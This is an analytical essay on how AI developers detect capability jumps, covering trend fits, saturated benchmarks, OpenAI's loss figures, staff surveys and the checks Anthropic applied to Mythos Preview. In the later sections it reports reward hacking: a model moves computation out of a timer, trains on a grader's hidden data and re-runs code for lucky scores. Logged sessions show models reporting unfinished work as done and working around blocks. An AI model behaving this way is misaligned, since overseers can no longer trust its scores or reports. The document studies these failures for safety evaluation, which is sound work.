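The trend also depends on whose models go into it. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that began in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist splits the public index by company. OpenAI's pace roughly doubles in 2024, and Anthropic's not until late 2025. Anthropic's doubling shows up in public scores, without any internal models. The industry didn't speed up twice, because one company took over the lead from the other. A developer that watches only the industry trend could therefore miss a doubling of its own pace while it is still catching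 up to the leader.

### Why short series produce false breaks

A bend is easy to find, because a two-piece line with a breakpoint just before the newest model can pass exactly through the last score, whatever it is. Statisticians therefore penalize the extra flexibility. Epoch's two-piece fit uses the Bayesian information criterion, which allows extra adjustable numbers only if they reduce the error enough. A bend adds two, its position and its sharpness. With thirteen data points, a bend meets the criterion if it cuts the squared error by about a third. By the usual approximation, a bend will do that in roughly one in six series that are only noise around a straight line.

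The slope of a short final piece is also very uncertain. In an invented series, scores rise by a steady 15 points a year, a model comes out every two months, and each score has a typical error of 1.5 points. The slope of a line through the last three models then has a typical error of 6.4 points a year. Even though the trend hasn't changed, the slope ratio will be 1.5 or more about one time in eight, and 1.8 or more about one time in thirty. An analyst who can try eight breakpoints has more chances of a false alarm. If the eight were independent, at least one would pass a one-in-thirty test about a quarter of the time. Because they overlap, the true figure is lower, but it is still higher than one in thirty.

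An error of 1.5 points is realistic. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 155.1 in December 2025 with an interval from 153.0 to 157.2, and GPT-5.3 Codex scored 156.2 in February with an interval from 153.7 to 159.7. Each was a record when it came out, but the gap between them is smaller than the uncertainty in either. Using six models at the same spacing reduces the error on the slope from 6.4 points a year to about 2.2, but the extra models take another six months to arrive.

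One safeguard is to test the method on past data. In Epoch's version, the analyst fits each curve to the early data, scores its predictions of everything that came later, then adds one more model and repeats. Epoch judged its curves mainly by their errors over the next six months, which penalises curves that fit noise. Anthropic reportedly used a similar walk-forward check on its slope test, running it as of earlier dates to see how often it would have raised a false alarm. This is about the most direct estimate of specificity a developer can get. It is still rough, since even zero false alarms on twenty independent dates is compatible with a false alarm rate of up to 14%, and the people who designed the test had usually already seen the data it was checked on.

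Epoch also varied which models it counted. A company that releases models more often can seem to improve faster for that reason alone, so Epoch interpolated between releases in one version of the data. It also dropped single observations to see whether the best-fitting curve changed. A developer could run both checks in an afternoon. An alarm that disappears when one model is left out probably belongs on the lower steps of the ladder.

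Some sets of scores fit more than one explanation. METR published an AECI graph of Anthropic's models with a recent trend of about 29 points a year. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the LessWrong user dprkay (2026) then had Claude redraw the graph without trend lines, with public models only and with one model family at a time. METR reads the data as a doubling of pace, but dprkay finds that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by growth at 1.63 times the old pace also fits quite well. The two explanations imply rather different forecasts for the next model, so its score should help distinguish between them.

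Some real breaks from the trend look weakly supported at first, so waiting for certainty means recognizing them late. METR originally estimated that time horizons were doubling every seven months, and noted that the pace might have sped up in 2024 to one doubling every three to five months. *METR Time Horizons* recounts that this note was pretty speculative and rested on six data points. Later models confirmed it, with doublings about every three and a half months. A rule that ignored any six-point trend would have missed this one until the new pace was well established.

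### Why saturated tests produce misses

An evaluation is *saturated* once models score too high for it to separate them or rule anything out, and the formula for item response theory shows how quickly this happens. On a test of 100 questions matched to a model's ability, one extra unit of ability raises the score from 50 to 73. If the model is already four units above the questions, the same gain raises the score from 98 to 99. Estimating ability from the score has a typical error of 0.2 units in the first case and about 0.75 in the second, so a one-unit jump is clear on the harder test but hard to distinguish from luck on the easier one. If a model passes everything, the results give only a lower bound on its ability.

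This is why the interval on Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon is so wide. METR needs some tasks that a model can do and some that it can't, and according to the newsletter Understanding AI, Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," wrote METR's David Rein. METR's quarterly update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), still reported that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure."

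Saturation hides a jump in two ways. The score may hardly move, so no alarm goes off. Or the score may move, but with such a wide margin of error that a cautious analyst calls the result inconclusive, as could easily have happened with Mythos Preview. Both problems are worst for the strongest model, which is also the most likely to have jumped. A developer can reduce them by writing harder tests before it needs them, or by using tests with no maximum score. Anthropic's task of speeding up a training program has no maximum, so after a 52-fold result, a later model could still score 100-fold.

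An index can also miss whole areas of ability. A single straight line best fitted Epoch's fourth measure, which came from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems on which models get five attempts and no outside tools. Perhaps reinforcement learning hadn't targeted that kind of work. Epoch also had only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change in slope. The three measures that did accelerate rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where software can check answers. A jump in an area such as persuasion or laboratory planning might barely affect any of the four.

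The time-horizon scale can make steady progress look uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 of METR's tasks and 26 models, and estimated from the data how human working time relates to difficulty for an AI. Among tasks that take people between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. Models improving at a steady rate would seem to improve quickly up to 30 minutes and then slow down. An alarm set on doublings of the time horizon would be too sensitive in the 2-to-30-minute range and not sensitive enough above it.

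### The bend in OpenAI's loss

Loss is further from what users care about, but models are nowhere near a perfect score on it. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate." The model takes the first three words and assigns a probability to each possible next word. The tester takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to "chocolate," repeats this for each word in a long text, and averages the results. That average is the loss, also called *log-perplexity*. Strictly, the model predicts *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words.

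On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's loss figures back to GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to produce major results in mathematics. If these figures are averages per token, as in Raschka's account, the models typically gave the correct token a probability of 37%, 40% and 47% respectively.

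METR fitted a two-piece line to pretraining loss two days later. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) uses a series of 13 models, with an unreleased one left out of the fit. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until a breakpoint in February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after it, which is 7.1 times as fast.

The 0.156 seems more reliable than the 7.1 ratio, because the earlier trend was far from steady. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, more than three and a half years' worth at the fitted rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss then changed little from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later, before improving again from GPT-5.3 onwards. The old slope is small because it averages one big step with a long flat stretch, and dividing by it makes the ratio very large. Compared with the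 pace of the GPT-4 step, the recent fall is fast but much less extraordinary.

The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible, because OpenAI admits that it had little held-out text to test on. All of that text comes from the company's own codebase, and Ord points out that developers now train their models on more code. The loss could therefore drop because a model got better at predicting code, even if it improved little at anything else.

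Some evidence counts against the second of these worries. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the loss of 19 open-weight models on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection, all written after the models' training data ended. Losses on the three collections correlated strongly, and the main result was the same with each. This suggests that code is a fair stand-in for text in general, at least for those models. It doesn't show whether OpenAI's models have become unusually good at OpenAI's kind of code. OpenAI could find out by running the same models on a large body of recent prose.

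Mowshowitz also relays a concern that the figures may not correct for the new tokenizer (the software that cuts text into tokens) that OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the change would have raised the loss per token from then on and hidden some real improvement. If so, the early slope is too flat and 7.1 is too high, but a change made in 2024 can't produce a bend in 2026.

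Strangely, the bend doesn't appear in the benchmark scores. METR's breakpoint falls in the month GPT-5.3 Codex came out, but that model was only about one point above the previous record on Epoch's index (ECI). From GPT-5.2 Pro in December to GPT-5.4 Pro in March, the record rose at about 15 points a year, almost exactly the usual pace. An alarm based on ECI would not have gone off during the start of the largest change in OpenAI's pretraining since GPT-4.

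Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's possible explanation, which is that models differ in how well they use many tokens of output. Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, while benchmarks usually let it reason at length, so a model that predicts better may not reason better to the same degree. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note it reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports. If it is right, the low loss may reflect ability that later training has yet to bring out, and a developer should treat it as a warning about the next few models as well as the current one.

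Outsiders learned of the bend about nine months after METR's breakpoint. Pachocki writes that publishing took some thought because the figures give competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position. METR dates models by release, but engineers can read the loss earlier, so the first low figure was probably available inside the company before February. Staff would have needed two or three more models after that to see that the pace had changed, but OpenAI could still have known several months before the public did.

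### Loss as a warning and as a limit

Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction. He expects further transformative abilities when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. Besides using loss as a warning, he therefore proposes common limits, based on loss and other measurements, that developers would promise not to cross until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. At the pace METR measured, a developer whose model has a loss of 0.76 would reach the 0.68 to 0.70 range in about five to six months.

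Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in reply, and objected that loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds. Faisal (2026) points out in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. The three Claude Sonnets would have passed or failed together because their losses were nearly equal.

According to Kaplan, a model's loss gives a rough minimum for its capability, though the model may be more capable than that. A loss well below forecast is therefore a good reason to raise an alarm, but a loss exactly on forecast doesn't show that there was no jump, since o3 scored 22 points higher on AECI than GPT-4o at nearly the same loss.

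Ivanov's study gives a rough estimate of how much progress an alarm based on loss would miss. Among its 19 models, a newer model with the same loss as an older one scored 6.9 ECI points higher for each year between them. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of their progress (52%, interval 35% to 75%) happened without any change in loss. Ivanov concludes that a limit on loss could at most halve the pace of progress, if the result carries over to the leading companies, which is far from certain. Under such a limit, those companies would put more effort into whatever it didn't restrict.

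Kaplan worries about that too, since a cap could push companies towards smaller pretrained models with heavier and possibly less safe reinforcement learning. Kaplan instead proposes measuring general ability after all training (using an index such as ECI), whether models can evade safety monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would verify the figures. These measures cover much more than loss does, but most of them need a finished model, so they lack the main advantage of loss as an alarm. The index would also have the saturation problem.

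Comparing models from different companies is even harder. Davidmanheim (2026) argues in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's tokenizer cuts text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's does, and shorter pieces are easier to predict. Anthropic's models would therefore look closer to any fixed limit than equally good ones from OpenAI. Correcting for text length would help, and so would a shared test set. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks a third party could build such a test set fairly easily.

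*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) considers a simple version of such a limit, in which companies train no model with a lower loss for at least a few months. One concern it raises is that companies could game the limit. A model that never writes the letter Z has an infinitely bad loss on ordinary text, but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would catch that trick, but might struggle with subtler ones, such as a new training objective that makes next-token prediction look worse. Another concern is overhang, in which companies keep discovering better methods that the limit prevents them from using. Whoever broke the limit, or was first to train after it ended, could then improve very quickly.

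They still support the proposal because delay is useful even if companies later catch up, and because rules can improve after a weak start. But they prefer limits that also restrain research into better methods, and they think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for further training to produce a superhuman AI researcher.

Much of this dispute is about comparing companies and setting rules that bind them, so it matters less for an alarm inside one company. Engineers there can keep the tokenizer and test set fixed, and they have little reason to distort their own measurements. They only need to know whether the current run is beating its forecast, and they can learn that from the loss weeks before they could from any benchmark. If the company then decides that a low enough loss will stop the run, the team responsible for the run has a reason to make the loss look higher, so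 someone outside that team should probably measure it.

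## Can researchers' own judgement serve as an alarm?

When a test has no questions hard enough for a new model, a developer can still ask the people who use the model. Anthropic relied mainly on their answers when it released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In the system card, a document describing the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 had saturated most of its automated tests of AI research ability. In one test, the model had to speed up a piece of low-level code. Anthropic treated a 300-fold speed-up as equal to 40 hours of expert work, and Opus 4.6 reached 427-fold with an experimental scaffold (software that gives a model tools and organises its work). The tests had been useful only while models failed them, because failing showed that a model was still below the capability threshold.

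To cross that threshold, a model would have to be able to do the whole job of an entry-level, remote Anthropic researcher. So the company asked 16 of its technical staff whether there was a more than 50% chance that better scaffolding and tools could turn Opus 4.6 into a drop-in replacement for such a researcher within three months. Anthropic thought that measuring effects on real work might be cheaper and ultimately more accurate than building another set of tests.

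### Three rounds of answers

In the survey for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in autumn 2025, none of seven researchers thought the model could do the job. In the survey for Opus 4.6, 11 of 16 thought replacement unlikely, three thought it likely with three months of work, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five again and concluded that each had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. It published the result as 0 of 16.

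In April, Anthropic surveyed 18 people about Mythos Preview. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of being able to after three months of work on scaffolding. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would also fall if it talked to the respondents, but it didn't talk to them this time.

Before any follow-up, five of 16 people had raised an alarm about Opus 4.6, and at most five of 18 had done so about Mythos Preview, the model that broke Anthropic's trend. The survey therefore gave little sign of the company's best-documented jump. That isn't surprising with so few people, since about 13 of the 18 would have had to raise an alarm for the rise to be statistically significant (Fisher's exact test). The two groups may also have differed. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic deliberately included people in infrastructure and maintenance, whereas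 earlier surveys had concentrated on heavy users. Heavy users know best what a model can do, but their work may be unusually easy to automate.

The question is also poorly suited to detecting jumps, because it is about a fixed level of ability and a model can improve enormously without reaching that level. Anthropic did ask staff to compare successive improvements, and nobody rated the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 as larger than the one from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5. If the company had asked the same people to make that comparison for Mythos Preview, a change in their answers would have been much easier to interpret.

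### METR's objections

Anthropic's February risk report relied on the same 16 answers. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, goes through the survey in detail. METR had seen the questions, which Anthropic did not publish in full.

Its most serious objection to the questionnaire is that the lowest answer on offer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)." Someone who put the chance at one in a thousand had to tick the same box as someone who put it at 45%. Every trigger worked out earlier, from 0.2% for a retest to 20% for a full hold, falls inside that box. All 16 people could have given the most reassuring answer while believing that the risk was high enough to stop work on the model.

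METR also thinks the wording may have encouraged low answers. The survey was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey," where ASL-4 is the stricter safety level that Anthropic associated with crossing the threshold. Staff read in the introduction that their answers would be one of the main inputs for ruling that level in or out. The most important question was in a table about abilities that "we don't expect to see in the next 3 months." METR classed the wording as a minor issue, and nobody has measured how much it affected the answers. Anthropic could easily measure this by giving half of the next group a neutrally worded version.

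The follow-up has a similar problem. People may find it harder to give an alarming answer in conversation than on a form, and Anthropic followed up only with those whose first answers had been alarming. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, though it read only summaries of the conversations. Anthropic had a reasonable motive for contacting the five, since several seemed to contradict themselves. Some, for example, doubted that the model could manage week-long tasks even with human help. But some of the other 11 may have contradicted themselves too.

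Even without any pressure, following up only the alarms biases the result. Suppose the model can replace an entry-level researcher in the areas where four of the 16 respondents work. Three of them notice and say so, and one doesn't. Two people in other areas say yes by mistake. The company interviews the five who said yes, clears up both mistakes, and also talks one of the three correct respondents out of their answer. That leaves two hits, two misses and no false alarms. A perfect interviewer would have kept all three hits but still left the original miss, because nobody interviewed the person who had overlooked the change.

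The interview acts as a second test, as in the earlier rule of calling a hold only when both tests flagged a checkpoint, so this procedure can never increase the number of hits. Anthropic's guess that the Mythos Preview numbers would fall after a dialogue is therefore almost certain to be right if the dialogue includes only the people who raised an alarm.

The count was also wrong. One of the five people Anthropic contacted about Opus 4.6 never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different." In its original review, METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. METR proposed saying instead that 15 participants put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one did not directly answer. It dropped the objection from its updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct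 the report.

METR also called the small sample a minor issue, but it limits what the survey can rule out. If a share p of all technical staff would say yes, the chance that 16 independently chosen people all say no is (1 − p)¹⁶, which is 5% when p is about 17%. So even a genuine 0 out of 16 is consistent, at 95% confidence, with roughly one in six staff saying yes. With seven respondents, as for Sonnet 4.5, the upper limit on that share is 35%. Getting it below 1% would take about 300 respondents, all saying no.

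Those figures assume that respondents form their opinions independently, but colleagues discuss their views and read the same internal messages. If their answers had a correlation of 0.2, 16 people would provide about as much information as four independent ones, and the limit would rise from 17% to 53%. A larger sample also wouldn't correct a mistake that everyone shares, because the limit applies to how many people hold an opinion, not to whether it is right.

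METR's broader complaint is that Anthropic asked about the wrong thing. AI systems could write all the code, run all the experiments and analyse the results while people still chose the direction of research. This would fall short of full automation but could still speed up progress enormously, and a survey about replacing researchers might miss it.

METR still agreed with Anthropic that Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. But it didn't think the survey had shown this, and wrote that on the original report's evidence alone it "would likely disagree." METR agreed because of its own test results and because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field. Much of that evidence appeared only after the release, so Anthropic could not have used it as an advance warning.

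METR recommended adding an answer such as "very unlikely," defined as below 1%, or letting respondents give any percentage. It also wanted neutral wording, more respondents, and a description of what access respondents had to the model and for how long. Those access details matter because METR particularly doubts that people can judge the best performance anyone could get from a model they have barely used. It suggested that Anthropic also report measures that might move earlier, such as how efficiently its algorithms use computing power.

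### How well people judge their own speed-up

METR's doubts about self-report come partly from an experiment it ran in the first half of 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly decided, for each task, whether the developer could use AI. In a later update, METR (2026) reports that tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had thought that AI was making them faster, and were wrong by about 40 percentage points on average.

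METR (2025) considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a more robust lesson than the slowdown. That lesson is also more relevant to an alarm, but it doesn't show that Anthropic's staff were underestimating Opus 4.6. The developers in METR's study overestimated how much AI helped, an error that would produce false alarms. The leading title and one-sided follow-up in Anthropic's survey would tend to produce misses. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so we can't apply a correction factor to the answers.

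The slowdown is probably out of date. In August 2025 METR began a second experiment, which collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the ten developers who had also taken part in the first experiment (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less time for the 47 new developers (15% less to 9% more).

METR thinks these figures understate the savings, because the people and tasks that benefited most from AI tended to be missing from the study. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Some people wouldn't join, partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. METR now believes AI probably speeds developers up more than it did in early 2025, but has only very weak evidence of how much. Checking self-reports against an experiment becomes harder as models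 improve, because fewer people are willing to work without them.

METR (2026) then surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, asking separately how much AI increased their speed and the value of their work. The two can differ, because someone might use AI to build an elaborate dashboard in an afternoon even though the dashboard hardly matters. The median answer was threefold for speed and between 1.4-fold and twofold for value, depending on the wording. A company worried about AI accelerating its research should care more about value, so a survey about speed will probably make its alarm too sensitive.

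METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR weakly favours the explanation that they knew about the earlier experiment and adjusted their answers towards the truth, but they may have adjusted too far or do different work. METR also examined the seven people who reported gains in value of tenfold or more on at least two questions. It could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Extreme answers like these are the ones that would set off an alarm, so it is worth asking for examples of the work before escalating. METR suspects that Anthropic's staff also overestimated when they reported a roughly fourfold productivity gain from Mythos Preview.

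A steady bias is less of a problem for an alarm than for an estimate. If the same people always overstate their gains by half, a sudden doubling in their answers is still evidence of a real change. But the bias has to stay the same, which is more likely if the same people answer the same question each time. METR hopes to repeat its survey with the same participants. In the first round, people recalled a 1.3-fold gain in value for March 2025, reported a twofold gain for March 2026 and forecast a 2.5-fold gain for March 2027. In March 2027, METR can compare the forecast with what the same people report.

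### What Anthropic used next

Anthropic's system cards for its next two Mythos models report no new survey about replacing researchers. In June, Anthropic based its assessment of Claude Mythos 5 mainly on day-to-day use, in which the model did "not seem close" to being able to substitute for research staff. It also considered unpublished measures of how much AI was speeding up its work, including productivity estimates.

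To back up the judgement about daily use, Anthropic had Claude search for mistakes in 886 internal sessions with a nearly final version of the model. It found 41 in which the model had stated an unverified guess as fact, 16 in which it had reported work as done or verified when it wasn't, and nine in which it had worked around a block instead of stopping. These are good reasons to doubt that Mythos 5 could replace a careful engineer, and a recorded session is much easier to check than an opinion. But a search for mistakes won't find unexpected successes. Anthropic also described several sessions meant to be typical, most of them chosen because they were near the median in value. A capability jump would probably show first in the best sessions, so a developer looking for one should search the same logs for work that no earlier model had managed.

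By September, Anthropic had added a test called CoBench to its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1. The model gets a snapshot of the company's code, logs, documents and internal messages from a past date and has to diagnose a problem that engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its researchers would score at least 85%. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August report, gives scores of 54.8% for Mythos Preview, 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 62.8% for an unreleased system called Model 2. On AECI, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead. Tests built from a company's real work can therefore show a difference that barely appears in a general index. But they cover only problems with a known answer. Anthropic also reports that its staff found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more useful than Claude Opus 5 for such work, even though it scored slightly lower.

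The main judgement still rests on everyday experience, and it is harder to audit than the survey was. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer formed the judgement by talking to employees and watching their work. Anthropic called it informed but conceded that its basis was difficult to show to outsiders. METR could criticise the survey in detail because the survey had fixed questions and a count of the answers. An overall impression has neither, so nobody can check later who was right.

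### Designing a better survey

A survey meant as an alarm should begin as soon as staff have used a checkpoint for a week or two, and it should go to the same randomly chosen group each time. A few heavy users should also answer, with their results kept separate, because they are more likely to notice a change first. The random group shows how widely the change has spread.

Each person should give a percentage in answer to a neutrally worded question, such as "What is the probability that this model could do an entry-level researcher's job within three months?" They should also compare the step from the last model to this one with the step before it. METR recommends asking managers and productivity researchers too, because they may judge value better than the people doing the work. Their answers seem at most a supplement for early warning, since managers usually hear about a surprising result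 after the engineer who saw it.

Anthropic hadn't decided in advance how many yes answers would rule the threshold in or out, though it expected many from most parts of the company if a model had crossed it. Choosing a trigger in advance is better, but the trigger shouldn't be an average alone. If 15 people say 1% and one says 90%, the average is 6.6%, enough for a full hold in the ladder where a miss is treated as 50 times as bad as a hold. The median is 1%, which would barely justify restricting access. Neither number is much use until somebody has asked the one person what they saw. Several early claims that Mythos Preview had made a research breakthrough shrank when Anthropic looked into them, so this conversation may well end the alarm, but it should still happen within a day or so.

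The follow-up should also include a random sample of the people who weren't worried. The interviewer should ask everyone the same questions and, ideally, not know anyone's first answers. Suppose 11 people gave low probabilities and the company interviews five of them at random. If one of the five raises their estimate sharply, about two of the 11 would probably do so. A company with only 16 respondents could interview them all. It should publish the counts from before and after the interviews, as Anthropic did for Opus 4.6.

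The last improvement is to record forecasts that somebody can score later. "Will this model complete at least half of these 20 week-long tasks without help by 30 June?" will have an agreed answer, unlike "Could this model replace a researcher?", which may never have one. A common measure is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the model fails, a colleague who said 10% scores 0.01 and one who said 40% scores 0.16. If it succeeds, they score 0.81 and 0.36.

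One outcome reveals little about either person. Ten questions a quarter would produce 40 outcomes in a year, about enough to tell apart the two forecasters described earlier, without the seven-year wait for real alarms. The questions need to cover different kinds of work, because ten forecasts that all depend on whether one model turns out well are closer to a single forecast. Someone good at predicting test results may be no better than anyone else at recognising a jump, so the company should also score what people said about each new model once its capabilities are clear.

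## How is a reported jump checked?

Staff often have to check a surprising score or a colleague's concern while others are already using the model. It makes sense to start with the quick checks. Staff look for faults in the test, then for cheating by the model, and then try to repeat the result. If the result passes these checks, they compare it with the model's everyday work, look for the cause, and ask someone outside the company. A careless check can wrongly dismiss a real jump. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview covers nearly all of these steps.

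### Faults and cheating

While testing Mythos Preview, Anthropic found a bug in its test software that limited every model to 200,000 tokens of context (the text a model can take into account at once), even if the model could handle a million. Staff re-ran the tests on the older Claude Opus 4.6 and updated its scores, which didn't change any earlier conclusion. If they had lifted the limit only for the new model, the gap between the two might have looked too large.

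With the limit in place for both models, the bug could only hide ability. A fault in Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, also hid ability because the grading had marked some successful answers as wrong. People naturally look for faults when a score is surprisingly high, but they would probably miss faults like these two, which lowered scores. A team that wants to avoid missing a jump should also check some unremarkable results.

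A model can also get a high score by cheating, which researchers call *reward hacking*. Mythos Preview did this in two ways that Anthropic hadn't seen before in these tests. In the test that asks a model to speed up a training program, the source of the 52-fold result, it moved the real computation into a function that ran outside the timed part of the program. The timer then measured little more than looking up an answer. In a forecasting test, it found the data that the grader used and trained its forecasting program on it.

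Anthropic's software checks every transcript for cheating and technical problems. Staff discarded the runs it flagged and read all the top-scoring transcripts. These checks should protect a score based on the best run, but the training test's score is an average. Suppose nine runs each reach 50-fold honestly and a tenth run reaches 500-fold by cheating. The average is 95-fold, nearly double the true figure. A human reviewer would catch that run because it has the top score. Subtler cheating in a run with a middling score could get past both checks, especially if the software was built to recognise older tricks.

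Throwing out the run doesn't show that the alarm was false. Finding the grader's hidden data takes some skill, so if no earlier model had done it, the cheating may itself be a sign of a jump.

### Repeating the result

The simplest way to repeat a result is to run the same test again, but each model has to get the same number of attempts, because extra attempts give more chances for a lucky result. In one of Anthropic's transcripts, Mythos Preview was asked to make a program run faster. After it finished improving the code, it ran about 160 more experiments, most of which re-ran identical code in the hope of a lucky measurement. The typical time was about 7.58 microseconds, and the model recorded a run of 7.473 as a new best. By its own estimate of the noise, that was about two standard deviations better than usual. If the noise follows a bell curve, 160 runs of unchanged code should produce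 three or four results that good by luck alone. Staff who keep re-running a checkpoint until it beats the forecast will raise false alarms in the same way.

Changing the test slightly can help show whether a reported jump depends on a single trick. Anthropic gave models 50 kinds of crash in an old version of the Firefox browser and asked them to turn one into a working attack. The test setup lacked some of the browser's usual defences. Mythos Preview did far better than earlier models, but nearly all its successes relied on the same two bugs, so the apparent leap may have come from a single trick. Staff removed those two bugs and ran the test again, and Mythos Preview still came out ahead. Across the two versions, it used four different bugs, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, and not reliably.

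Anthropic checked whether the upward bend in its general index, AECI, depended on the choice of benchmarks. It recalculated the scores 100 times, each time using a random 80% of the benchmarks, and also tried leaving out whole families of tests. The bend remained, though its size varied a lot.

An outside tester tried an early version of Mythos Preview on an unpublished machine learning problem, so the answers were less likely to have leaked into its training data. The model found four of the five key insights, while Opus 4.6 found two. An experienced engineer would probably have needed several days to a week to find and test those four. The result adds useful support from different material, but it covers only one problem, which was unusually easy to check automatically.

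### Comparing the score with real work

A model whose capabilities have really jumped should be better at the work people give it. To check this, Anthropic relied mainly on its Responsible Scaling Officer's impression of everyday use. To support that impression, the company published extracts from work in which Mythos Preview had failed.

In one case, a user asked for a tutorial on making programs run well on a particular kind of chip. The user twice asked the model to check its facts but still found four factual errors. The model also mistook a training run's target for its progress and reported that the run had finished. In another case, the user asked whether Anthropic's own software interface accepts two messages in a row from the same user. The model said yes but gave a wrong explanation for some related code, then said no and cited documentation from memory. When the user told it to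 test this, the interface accepted the messages.

These are believable failures, and a good engineer would probably have run that test first. But Anthropic found them by searching complaints about Claude, so they are weak evidence of how often the model fails or how good its best work is. A fairer comparison would be to give the new model and its predecessor the same week's tasks and have someone judge the results without knowing which model produced them.

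### Did AI cause the bend?

Anthropic accepted that its progress had accelerated and asked whether AI had caused it. For most safeguards the cause makes no difference, since a model whose hacking skill came from a human idea is just as dangerous as one whose skill came from AI's work. The cause matters for the feedback loop in which each model speeds up work on the next. Anthropic's threshold in April 2026 therefore counted only the speed-up that came from AI, and the company gave four reasons for thinking this speed-up was less than a doubling.

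Anthropic interviewed the people behind the gains it could identify, and they credited human research done without significant help from AI. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence, but also the hardest to support in public because the details were commercially sensitive, though some outside reviewers saw more. Readers have to trust that the interviews covered the gains that mattered, and that researchers can tell how much an AI assistant contributed to their own success. This account has some support from METR, which later judged that causes other than AI probably played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025, shortly before Mythos Preview appeared inside Anthropic.

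Another argument was that the bend reflects the work that went into building Mythos Preview, so if AI did cause it, the credit belongs to earlier models. Anyone can check this logic, and it is correct as far as it goes, but it is reassuring only if the interviews were right that earlier models had contributed little. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a critique from an AI safety group, objects that the argument "seems backward." If weaker models had already sped up research a great deal, a stronger one should speed it up more.

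Anthropic also reported that, in the first weeks of internal use, several people said Mythos Preview had independently made a major research contribution. Staff looked into each claim and found that the contribution was real, but smaller than reported or different in kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. In others, it became less clear who deserved credit once staff had worked out the full sequence of events. Anthropic did not identify any of the cases, and it conceded that following up only the positive claims introduces some bias. Nobody seems to have looked for contributions that staff had overlooked.

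### What a fourfold productivity gain implies

Anthropic argued that the roughly fourfold productivity gain its technical staff had reported doesn't make progress four times as fast, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. It estimated that the gain sped up overall progress by less than a factor of two, and that doubling the pace would take a gain roughly ten times as large, or about 40-fold.

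Redwood Research's main complaint is that nobody outside Anthropic knows what "4×" means. It could mean that AI is as valuable as having every employee do four hours' work, including meetings and thinking, in each hour. Or it could mean that last week's tasks would have taken four times as long without AI, which is a much weaker claim because speed can rise more than the value of the work. Redwood's rough estimate for the stronger meaning is 1.55×, and it thinks well-informed Anthropic employees would give a figure closer to 1.5 than to 4.

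Counting output has a similar weakness. By mid-2026 Anthropic's engineers were each producing about eight times as many lines of code per day as in 2021 to 2024, but Anthropic says that figure almost certainly overstates the real gain.

Redwood also disputes the step from productivity to progress. Its simple model is

research speed = L^a × C^(1 − a)

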